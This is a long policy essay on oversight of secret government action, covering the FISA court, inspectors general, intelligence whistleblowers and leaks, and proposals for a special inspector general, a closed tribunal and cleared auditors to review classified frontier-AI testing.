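In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order from the FISA court to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russian intelligence. The court renewed the order three times. Page couldn't dispute the applications because he didn't know about them, and the judges had to rely on what the FBI told them.

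In early 2018 Republicans and Democrats on the House intelligence committee published opposing memos about whether the FBI had misled the court, and the public had little chance of working out who was right. Sagar expects this kind of partisan disagreement from secret committees.

Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, could compare the applications with the FBI's own files, and his office interviewed more than 100 witnesses. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. For example, the FBI hadn't told the court that another US agency had approved Page as a contact for several years, or that Page had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the agency. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial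 evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation, but he wasn't satisfied with the FBI's explanations for the errors.

His office then examined a sample of 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. FBI rules require agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement they make to the court. In March 2020 the auditors reported that the FBI couldn't find the files for four of the 29, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements.

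The FBI and Justice Department lawyers reviewed the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court, but considered only four material. In their final report in September 2021, the auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the rules on supporting documents. The sample suggests careless record-keeping more than widespread deception, although the department was judging the seriousness of its own mistakes. The FISA court ordered changes after the Page report, and might never have done so without an inspector general who could see the files behind the applications.

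However, Horowitz complained in his *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* to the Senate that he was the only federal inspector general who couldn't investigate misconduct by his own agency's lawyers. This gap matters for secret law because Justice Department lawyers often write it.

### The dismissals of January 2025

An inspector general with full access to information may still hesitate to criticise a president who can dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's description of the removal power as "a powerful tool for control". The president can dismiss most inspectors general at the larger agencies, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason.

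In January 2025, days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without doing either. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025). Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. As CBS News reported, she wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious." (The IGA is the Inspector General Act.)

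But Reyes didn't reinstate them. She held that the lack of notice violated the statute but didn't cause the kind of extraordinary harm that would justify reinstatement. Trump could also have dismissed them again after giving proper notice. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The notice rule therefore gives Congress time to protest if the president follows it, but it doesn't stop him from dismissing an inspector general.

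The Homeland Security inspector general, who kept his job when others were dismissed, complained to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office and had denied or revoked its access to at least eight databases, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. His complaint shows that inspectors general can still report to Congress, and that an agency can hinder one without dismissing anyone. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* says the view that Trump has brought inspectors general under his control is largely, but not entirely, correct, and gives Congress much of the blame.

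### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The privacy board, an independent agency that reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes, was supposed to have more protection from one-party control. No more than three of its five members may come from the same party. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members. This left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

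Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued the following month. Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order on 1 July. In October it put the appeal on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

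In mid-2026, the Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and the president may now dismiss members of certain other independent bodies at will, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The privacy board's members have a harder case in one respect, because the law governing the board doesn't expressly require the president to have a reason for dismissing them.

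Their lawyer told the appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it took the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted the clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The appeal was still pending in mid-November. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warns that the case could affect other agencies.

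The board still produces some work. In April 2026, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies, the board published a staff report on the law. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which supports renewal, the report found that the FBI's searches for information on Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that the FBI followed the newest search rules 98.5% of the time.

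These figures are useful, and outsiders could hardly have collected them. But a staff report from a board with one member can't give Congress two informed opinions to compare, as the full board did in 2023. Its members split three to two over whether the FBI should need a court's approval for such searches, and they published their disagreement.

### The lawful route for intelligence whistleblowers

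A federal employee who sees wrongdoing can usually go straight to Congress. A law of 1912 protects this right, but there is an exception for classified information, as an advocacy group explains in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nonpartisan Whistleblower Advocacy Group Defends Grassley’s Arctic Frost Whistleblowers*. In 1998 Congress created a separate procedure for intelligence employees and contractors, parts of which are now in the U.S. Code. It works roughly as follows:

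1. The employee reports an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law or a false statement to Congress, to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible.
3. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or doesn't pass it on accurately, the employee can contact the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

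The person who has to forward the complaint may therefore be its subject or work for its subject. In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. But the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, didn't forward it on time, because the Office of Legal Counsel advised him that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern.

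Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed without telling them what was in it. They could then demand to see it, and they received it in late September after a public dispute. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. His case shows that disclosing only that a secret exists can be valuable, though the person who discloses it may lose their job.

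The procedure also doesn't cover disagreements about public policy, which don't count as urgent concerns. An employee who thinks a programme is wrong may have nobody useful to tell if the agency, lawyers and judges all consider it legal. The committees may agree to listen, but they may have known about the programme for years.

Retaliation is another obstacle. The law forbids agencies from punishing intelligence employees for using the procedure, but contractors didn't get similar statutory protection until 2018. Employees generally have to take retaliation complaints to inspectors general and other executive branch officials instead of a court. An agency can also end a career by revoking a security clearance, and its reason may be hard to prove.

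### What Snowden's leak revealed about overseers

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many classified documents in 2013. The first story revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under its secret reading of "relevant". The main overseers already knew about the programme, since the FISA court had repeatedly approved it and the intelligence committees had received briefings about it.

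Inspectors general also knew about the bulk collection of phone records, which was part of the surveillance that President Bush started after September 2001. The inspectors general of five agencies reviewed that surveillance in 2009. The public version of their report mentioned "other intelligence activities" without saying what they were, so readers could tell that something was being kept secret but not that it involved their own phone records.

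Supporters of the programme could fairly say that the system had worked as Congress intended, but nobody outside the secret system could challenge the overseers' reading of the law. The privacy board studied the programme after the leak, and in January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the statute didn't authorise it. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Once the public knew about the programme, a federal appeals court also found it unlawful, and Congress ended it.

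The main problem was therefore that the public could not see the legal question, rather than that overseers lacked access to it. Congress, the court and the inspectors general had enough information to explain the question publicly, but secrecy rules kept them from doing so.

### When a leak is justified

One leak's good effects don't justify employees in publishing whatever secrets they dislike. Sagar thinks democracies end up relying on leaks, but his *Secrets and Leaks* sets out five conditions for a justified disclosure. The disclosure should reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not do disproportionate harm to national security. The leaker should use the least drastic means available, which limits both how much they reveal and to whom, and should be willing to identify themselves so that the public can judge their motives.

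Snowden meets some of these conditions better than others. The court order for phone records was clear evidence, and he identified himself within days. It was less clear at the time whether the programme was an abuse, because judges had approved it. The strongest objection is that he took and handed over far more than the documents about domestic surveillance. Many of the other documents described spying on foreign targets, which most Americans would expect the NSA to do. Someone could reasonably conclude that he was right to reveal the phone programme but wrong to reveal many of the other programmes.

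His supporters reply that he had no effective alternative. As a contractor he had weaker protection than an employee, and the people he could lawfully tell already knew about the phone records programme. This is a good reason to disclose that programme outside official channels, but it doesn't explain why journalists needed all the other documents he gave them.

Sagar's last condition, that officials who leak give their names, is also hard on people who have more to lose. An official who does so may be fired and imprisoned, so others who know about an abuse may stay silent. But if she remains anonymous, readers can't tell whether she wants to expose a crime or damage a rival.

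Pozen gives another reason not to rely on leaks for oversight. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), he asks why the US government condemns leaks loudly but punishes few of them. Federal prosecutors had brought only about a dozen cases over leaks to the press in nearly a century, although leaks were common and many came from senior officials.

He argues that the government tolerates leaks because doing so often suits the executive. Officials sometimes give journalists secret information on purpose, to test a policy or influence opinion, without admitting that the government is behind it. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would assume that any unpunished leak was official. Tolerating some unauthorised leaks makes it harder for readers to tell which are official. It also lets senior officials talk to the press without getting permission for every conversation.

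Some leaks clearly don't help the government, such as the 2005 reports about the CIA's secret prisons, after which congressional leaders quickly demanded an investigation into the damage. But if Pozen is right, the risk of punishment depends partly on who leaked and whom the leak embarrassed, not just on how much harm it did. A senior official who praises a secret programme may be safer than a junior one who reveals its faults, in which case the public will hear a biased selection of secrets.

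### Who would inspect a secret AI review

The NSA's inspector general is the obvious candidate to oversee the review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409, and could look at how the agency chose its classified threshold and whether it applied the threshold consistently. The inspectors general of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon could examine their departments' parts in the review. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out why the department's AI centre stopped publishing results.

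No inspector general could easily examine the whole review, because each normally covers only one agency. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, has no statutory inspector general. Someone trying to learn why a favoured company got early access to a model might therefore trace the decision to the White House and be unable to investigate further.

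Congress has solved a similar problem by creating special inspectors general for particular subjects. The one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan could trace spending through every agency involved, whereas the Pentagon's inspector general could look only at military spending. There were no active special inspectors general in 2026, but Congress could create one for frontier AI. The law should cover White House offices and require public reports. If it allowed an agency head to halt an inquiry, it should also require immediate notice to Congress. The special inspector general would need staff who could run and criticise a hacking test, since an auditor who only checked the paperwork might well not notice that the test was too easy.

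An inspector general would have little direct access to AI companies. Inspectors general can sometimes examine government contractors and grant recipients, but a developer that volunteers a model for testing isn't necessarily either. A company's employees may be the only people who can report that it gave the government a weaker version of its model or hid an earlier result.

### Protection for AI whistleblowers

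California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so a salesperson who reported a dangerous but lawful practice would have less protection than a safety researcher.

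The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people. Republican Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, MeriTalk reported. It would protect current and former AI employees who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill could therefore cover reports about dangers that no law forbids.

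The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who went to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The bill's supporters are particularly worried about contracts that discourage people from speaking after leaving a company. The Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had backed the bill. But the bill hadn't left its first committee by early June 2026.

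Neither law would help much with classified information. The federal bill protects "any lawful act" of disclosure, which probably wouldn't include a company engineer telling an uncleared official about a classified test, even one that had gone badly wrong. California can't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets, and its attorney general may have no right to see them. Trade secrets are easier to report, because a 2016 federal law lets people disclose them in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law.

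Suppose the NSA tells a developer that its model is below the classified threshold, and an engineer knows that the company disabled some of the model's abilities before the test. She can probably tell California about the disabled abilities, because the company knows about them independently of the NSA. She can't safely reveal the threshold or the classified result, although an investigator might need both to understand what happened. An NSA analyst who noticed the same thing could use the urgent-concern procedure. The engineer could use it only if she counted as an employee of an intelligence contractor, which isn't obvious for a company that volunteered.

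Congress could give the engineer a lawful route by naming an inspector general and cleared committee staff to whom any AI company employee could report classified concerns. The complaint should reach the committee and the agency head at the same time, to prevent a repeat of the 2019 delay. A published yearly count of complaints, including how many the inspector general found credible, would show whether anyone used the route. Whistleblowers would find it hard to stay anonymous, since only a few people at a company might know the result of a classified test. The law would therefore have to protect those whose employers can guess who they are, including from losing their clearances.

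## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, can stop an intelligence operation before it begins by refusing to issue an order. Neither an inspector general nor a congressional committee can do this on its own. The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven members from the federal trial judges.

### How an application reaches a judge

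Suppose the FBI suspects that an engineer in Ohio is passing designs to a foreign intelligence service. An agent writes up the facts, and lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division turn them into an application. The agent swears that the facts are true. A senior official, such as the FBI director, certifies that the surveillance has a significant foreign-intelligence purpose, and the attorney general or a close deputy approves the application. Since 2024 the government has also had to certify that it is accurate and complete, and to include any information that might clear the target, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). (ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

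The department normally sends the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court's lawyers read it, question the department and write an analysis for the judge on duty. The judge may ask for more facts, hold a hearing or tell the department that she won't approve the draft as it stands. The department can then revise the application or drop it.

The judge has to find probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that he uses the phone or account the FBI wants to monitor. She sees a sworn summary of the evidence, not the FBI's files. Nobody represents the engineer, because warning him would defeat the surveillance.

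Police get ordinary search warrants in the same one-sided way, but the suspect usually finds out about the warrant and can contest it at trial. Most people the FISA court allows the government to monitor never find out. In 2025 the court's electronic surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). That year the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information. Even when the government gives notice, trial judges almost never let defence lawyers read the surveillance application. The FISA court's judges therefore rarely learn that they approved a bad application.

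### Approving a programme instead of a person

Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, no judge approves individual targets. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court certifications that list the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. They also send each agency's rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the information it collects. The court checks whether the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and reviews how well each agency has followed its rules.

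Analysts then choose the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad, and American companies have to hand over the targets' communications. These include messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

The two systems differ in scale. The government filed 254 final applications for individual surveillance or searches in 2025. It had 349,823 Section 702 targets that year, while the court issued three Section 702 orders, one of them a refusal, according to ODNI. A judge who approves a certification can't know whether an analyst will have a good reason for choosing a particular target.

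### Is the court a rubber stamp?

By the usual count, the court approved nearly 34,000 final applications from 1979 to 2012 and rejected 11. Critics have long called it a rubber stamp, but the Justice Department files final applications after it has heard the court's objections. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts drafts that the department abandoned because the judge wasn't going to approve them, and changes made to proposed orders because of the court's review of a draft.

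These are its figures for applications to conduct electronic surveillance, physical searches or both:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

(One of the 2024 applications was still pending at the end of the year.)

The court changed or refused at least part of about 26% of the applications it decided in 2024, and 39% in 2025. The Justice Department reported far fewer changes for 2025. By its count, the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified eight of them. Both counts are accurate, but the department's covers only final applications, so it omits most of the disagreement between the court and the government.

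The higher figures don't prove that the court is strict, either. A modification can be as minor as an extra reporting requirement, though it can also shorten the order or change its target. The count leaves out cases in which the department added facts to satisfy a doubtful judge but didn't change the proposed order.

More importantly, an approval rate doesn't show whether the approved applications deserved approval. Suppose a court receives 100 applications, ten of which rest on a false but plausible statement. A careful judge and a careless one may both approve all 100. The judges who approved the Carter Page applications may have read every page attentively and still not known about the facts that the FBI had left out.

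### What the court found, and who told it

When an agency breaks the court's rules, the court can demand reports, hold hearings, and limit or end the agency's authority to conduct surveillance. The government must report to the court every violation that officials identify. But the court has no investigators. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court had to rely on the accuracy of the information the government provided.

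Walton had learned this from the bulk phone-records programme. The court had allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers it reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers reported that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of almost 18,000 numbers, of which only about 2,000 had met that standard. The lawyers had discovered this at an NSA briefing, more than two and a half years into the programme. The agency had described the list to the court inaccurately.

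Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the agency get the court's permission for searches, except when lives were at risk. According to the government, nobody at the NSA had fully understood how the system worked, so even an honest official couldn't have described it correctly.

The 2011 case concerned emails that the NSA collected from internet cables under Section 702. In May the government told the court that the NSA's equipment sometimes captured a whole bundle of messages because one of them mentioned a target. Judge John Bates asked how many messages between people inside the United States the NSA was collecting this way. The agency examined a sample of about 50,000 items, and Bates estimated from it that the number could be as high as 56,000 a year. In October he ruled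 that the agency's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. He approved tighter rules that November. His hard question and the change it forced are the best evidence that the court can do more than sign orders. But he could ask the question only after the government told him about the bundles, and the NSA did the counting. The public saw the ruling in August 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

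The court's later rulings mostly concern the FBI. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article, and the court called the violations "persistent and widespread". The people searched for included protesters, journalists and crime victims. In one case the FBI searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court got its information largely from Justice Department staff who audited the FBI's searches.

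Those audits could miss an entire category of searches. In August 2024 the department's overseers learned that FBI agents had a "filtering" tool that could pick out an American's messages without anyone recording or approving a search, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The department told the court in February 2025, and the FBI switched off the tool the next month but later restored it with changes, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian news report relaying a *Wired* investigation.

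This weakens the figures that supporters of Section 702 cite. The privacy board's 98.5% compliance rate for FBI searches covers April to November 2024, when nobody was counting searches made with the filter. The American Prospect (2026) adds that the evidence of improvement comes from the agencies themselves. The FBI may well have improved, and in March 2025 the court thought it seemed to be improving, but nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate for 2024.

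On 17 March 2026 the court reportedly ruled that narrowing results to one American's messages is itself a search, and ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters, but it let collection continue for another year. A 2024 law gave the government 180 days to declassify such a ruling or publish a summary, but it had done neither by 27 October, 44 days after the deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

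In all of these cases, government lawyers reported embarrassing violations by government agencies. They had reason to, since a lawyer who misleads a judge can lose their career. But the lawyers could report only what they knew, and they sometimes learned of violations years later.

### The amici

Since 2015 the court has been able to call on a panel of security-cleared outside advisers, most of them lawyers, known as *amici curiae* (friends of the court). It must appoint at least one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to the yearly Section 702 review, where the court may also decline to appoint an adviser if it finds that doing so would cause undue delay.

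The FISA court and the court that hears its appeals appointed amici curiae (outside advisers to the court) seven times in 2024, a year with 352 applications. Those appointments involved five people. Most applications raise no new legal question, so the low number isn't necessarily a failure, but it means that a judge usually hears only from the government.

Amici seem to make a difference when they appear. In January 2025 the FBI wanted to use a classified surveillance technique that raised new legal questions. The court appointed an amicus and then refused permission because the government hadn't shown probable cause that foreign agents were using each of the places or accounts it wanted to monitor, according to ODNI (2025). The judge might have reached the same result without the amicus.

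The influence of amici is clearer in a case about using Section 702 to vet travellers. An amicus warned that vetting could reveal the identities of Americans, and the court restricted what the NSA could share. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that the limits may be excessive, because officials vetting a traveller may need to know which American drug smuggler he is connected to.

An amicus advises the court and doesn't represent the target. She can't bring a case or appeal on her own when she loses. She wouldn't have caught the errors in the Page applications by reading them, because she would have seen the same summary as the judge. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to involve amici in more sensitive cases and give them more access to documents, but the proposal never became law.

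### The 2026 renewal debate

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed short extensions while it argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to look for Americans' messages, and amici got little attention as a result. In late April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches but no warrant requirement. A Senate vote to take up the bill failed 47 to 52 on 5 June, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House then rejected a short extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

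Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the court's approval from March remains valid for a year even without the statute. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection. As of 18 November, Congress hadn't decided whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

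Supporters of Section 702 couldn't find a majority to renew it before the sunset date, but the surveillance continued. An AI law with a sunset clause should therefore specify whether orders already in force expire when the law does.

### The Dutch alternative

The Netherlands gives a similar power to a small committee, the TIB, which began work in 2018. When a Dutch intelligence service wants to hack a computer or tap a phone, the responsible minister must approve first, and then the TIB decides whether the approval was lawful. If the TIB finds it unlawful, the operation can't go ahead. At least two of its three members must have long experience as judges, and the third, who also votes, has usually been a technical expert. The FISA court, by contrast, has to get technical advice from outside.

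Like the FISC, the Dutch TIB hears from only one side. But a second Dutch body, the CTIVD, can access the intelligence services' systems directly to see what they did with an approval, while a FISC judge has to ask the Justice Department.

Binding approval can slow operations. The Dutch intelligence services complained that the TIB's approach was too rigid for fast-moving hacking operations. A temporary law in force since July 2024 moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can intervene during an operation. The law also lets the government appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned over the plan in 2022. AI developers would probably make the same complaint about binding approval, because a month's delay can matter a great deal to them.

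### A closed tribunal for frontier AI

Executive Order 14409 gives developers no way to appeal decisions made under it. Congress could create a tribunal to hear challenges when the government restricts a model on secret grounds, for example by delaying its release or limiting who may use it. The FISA court excludes targets from the whole case, but this tribunal would only have to withhold some of the evidence from the developer, because the developer would already know about the restriction.

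Companies already have a limited version of this right under surveillance law. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a company that objects to a Section 702 demand can go to the FISA court, which has 30 days to decide, but a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo fought demands under an earlier law and lost in 2008. Its lawyers couldn't see some of the classified material that the judges read, and the public didn't learn until 2013 which company had sued. One of those lawyers, Marc Zwillinger, later became an amicus.

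An AI tribunal could improve on Yahoo's experience by working like this:

1. The government gives the developer a written order and an unclassified summary of its reasons. The summary has to contain enough detail for the developer to answer it.
2. The developer can challenge the order at once. The restriction stays in force during the case, but lapses if the tribunal hasn't ruled within 30 days, unless the tribunal itself grants a short extension.
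3. Two judges and a technical expert hear the case. A lottery among federal appeals judges picks the two judges, so that no single official chooses the bench.
4. A security-cleared advocate argues against the government on the secret evidence. She can read the full test logs, question the testers and ask an independent laboratory to repeat a test.
5. The tribunal can uphold, narrow or cancel the restriction. The government, the developer and the advocate can all appeal.
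6. The judges write a public ruling alongside the secret one, leaving out the sensitive facts, and publish it within 60 days.

Britain has used cleared advocates in immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. Once a special advocate has seen the secret evidence, she generally can't discuss the case with the person whose interests she represents, so it is hard for her to tell which claims are false. In 2009 the country's highest court ruled that people under certain anti-terrorism restrictions must be told enough about the case against them to give their advocate useful instructions. The unclassified summary in the first step serves the same purpose.

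Suppose the NSA finds that a new model passed nine of 12 hacking tasks, and the government limits the model to 20 partners. The developer believes the result is too high but can't see the tasks. It tells the advocate which public hacking exercises were in the model's training data. She checks the secret list and finds that four of the nine successes were on near-copies of those exercises. The tribunal orders a new test with fresh tasks. It also rules publicly that the government may not count a task whose solution the model has probably memorised. Publishing this rule would help every other developer and give an attacker almost no information.

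A tribunal like this would be good at catching mistakes in particular decisions. It could also notice when the government treated two similar models differently, and its published rulings would gradually show developers what the secret rules meant. The tribunal would have been useful to Anthropic in June 2026 if the statute had also covered export controls and let it suspend a restriction in an emergency.

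The sixth step will be the hardest to enforce. Congress set a deadline for publishing the FISA court's rulings, but the government missed it in September 2026. Having the judges write the public version themselves would remove one excuse for delay. But the executive branch would still want to check that version for secrets, and would argue that the president has final authority over classification.

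The tribunal's main weakness is that developers would only challenge restrictions they dislike, so nobody would challenge a decision to clear a dangerous model. Congress could let the advocate bring such cases and give her access to every clearance and waiver. She would still depend on the government's files, so she might never learn that a developer had weakened its model before the test unless an employee told her.

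Judges could decide whether officials had followed the statute and had evidence for their conclusion, but they could not settle how much hacking ability is too much. If the evidence were uncertain, they would probably defer to the NSA.

Informal pressure would be even harder for the tribunal to review. OpenAI says the government only asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so there would have been no order to challenge. The statute could require officials who want a delay to issue a formal order, but a developer that wanted government contracts might still agree to a delay requested privately by phone, and the tribunal would never hear about it.

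## Security clearances for private AI auditors

Judges, inspectors general and congressional staff would need help to tell whether a test of an AI model's hacking ability was sound. Most of the people best placed to help work for a few private organisations that test frontier models. A company is free to show these evaluators its own secrets, but they need security clearances, which only the government can grant, to see the government's.

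### How a company gets a clearance

The United States built its industrial security system for defence contractors. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, applies them to roughly 10,000 companies.

Suppose Lantern, an imaginary Californian nonprofit with 15 staff, wants to check the NSA's classified test of AI models. It first needs a facility clearance, which covers the organisation and not a building. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* gives the main requirements. The process goes roughly like this:

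1. Lantern finds a sponsor. It can't apply for itself. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and it must need the secrets for a legitimate government purpose, normally a contract.
2. The government examines who owns and influences Lantern. The organisation must be American and located in the United States. Foreign owners or backers mustn't have so much influence that clearing it would be against the national interest, though a company can sometimes solve this by agreeing to limit their role.
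3. The government vets Lantern's managers. The most senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances, and the last two must be US citizens.
4. The government vets the staff who will read the secrets. Investigators look into matters such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal records.
5. Lantern secures its premises. It needs a separate approval before it can store classified material, and until then its staff have to read the material somewhere else.
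6. Everyone with access signs a non-disclosure agreement that lasts for life. People who handle the most sensitive intelligence also agree to let the government review their writing on related subjects before they publish it.

The obligation to submit writing for review before publication is strict. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

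Cost is a minor obstacle to getting auditors cleared, and delay is a larger one. *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, puts the price of a background investigation at $735 for a Secret clearance and $6,240 for Top Secret. Top Secret investigations for all 15 of Lantern's staff would cost about $94,000. In 2025 a Top Secret case took around eight months on average, while developers release new models every few weeks or months. The government can shorten the wait by granting an interim clearance, or a limited one for a single, narrowly defined task.

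A facility clearance lasts until the government ends it, either because Lantern no longer needs the secrets or because it can't or won't protect them. Lantern must then return or dispose of all its classified material, which could include the evidence for its findings. The section on company clearances doesn't provide for an appeal. It also forbids a company to use its clearance in advertising, so Lantern couldn't tell potential clients about its clearance, the only thing that set it apart from other auditors.

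Lantern can't grant itself a security clearance, so someone else decides whether it may audit. The obvious sponsor for the NSA's test is the NSA, so the agency under examination could choose its examiner. An AI developer with a clearance for its defence work could perhaps sponsor the auditor of its own models, but that may be no better. Congress could require an outside body, such as the Government Accountability Office, to sponsor auditors. The Pentagon's security agency would still decide whether Lantern was eligible, but the officials who run the test couldn't exclude Lantern just by declining to sponsor it.

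### What an auditor needs to see

How much this matters depends on how much of an auditor's work involves government secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what a serious audit of an AI company would involve. They want auditors to check both whether the company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet outside standards. (Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate models for a living, so they have an interest in there being more audits.)

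They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how far an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, including versions without safeguards, and a few internal documents | Staff who don't follow the written policy; any deliberate concealment |
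| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff from several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
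| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult to achieve and the fourth infeasible.

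The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A developer may tightly control its public chatbot while its own engineers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. An auditor who saw only the chatbot would give a favourable verdict that didn't account for the internal version.

Security clearances come up only at the fourth level, where the auditors might have to verify an agreement between the United States and China. But whether an auditor needs a clearance really depends on whose secret it is:

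| What the auditor wants | How to get it |
|---|---|
| The model, with and without its safeguards | Contract |
| Internal memos, incident reports and staff interviews | Contract |
| Weights, source code and training methods | Contract, probably with work on the company's premises; export controls may exclude foreign nationals |
| The company's own hacking tests and results | Contract, unless officials have classified them |
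| The NSA's tasks, its threshold and its result for a particular model | Clearance |
| Intelligence about foreign attempts to steal weights | Clearance |

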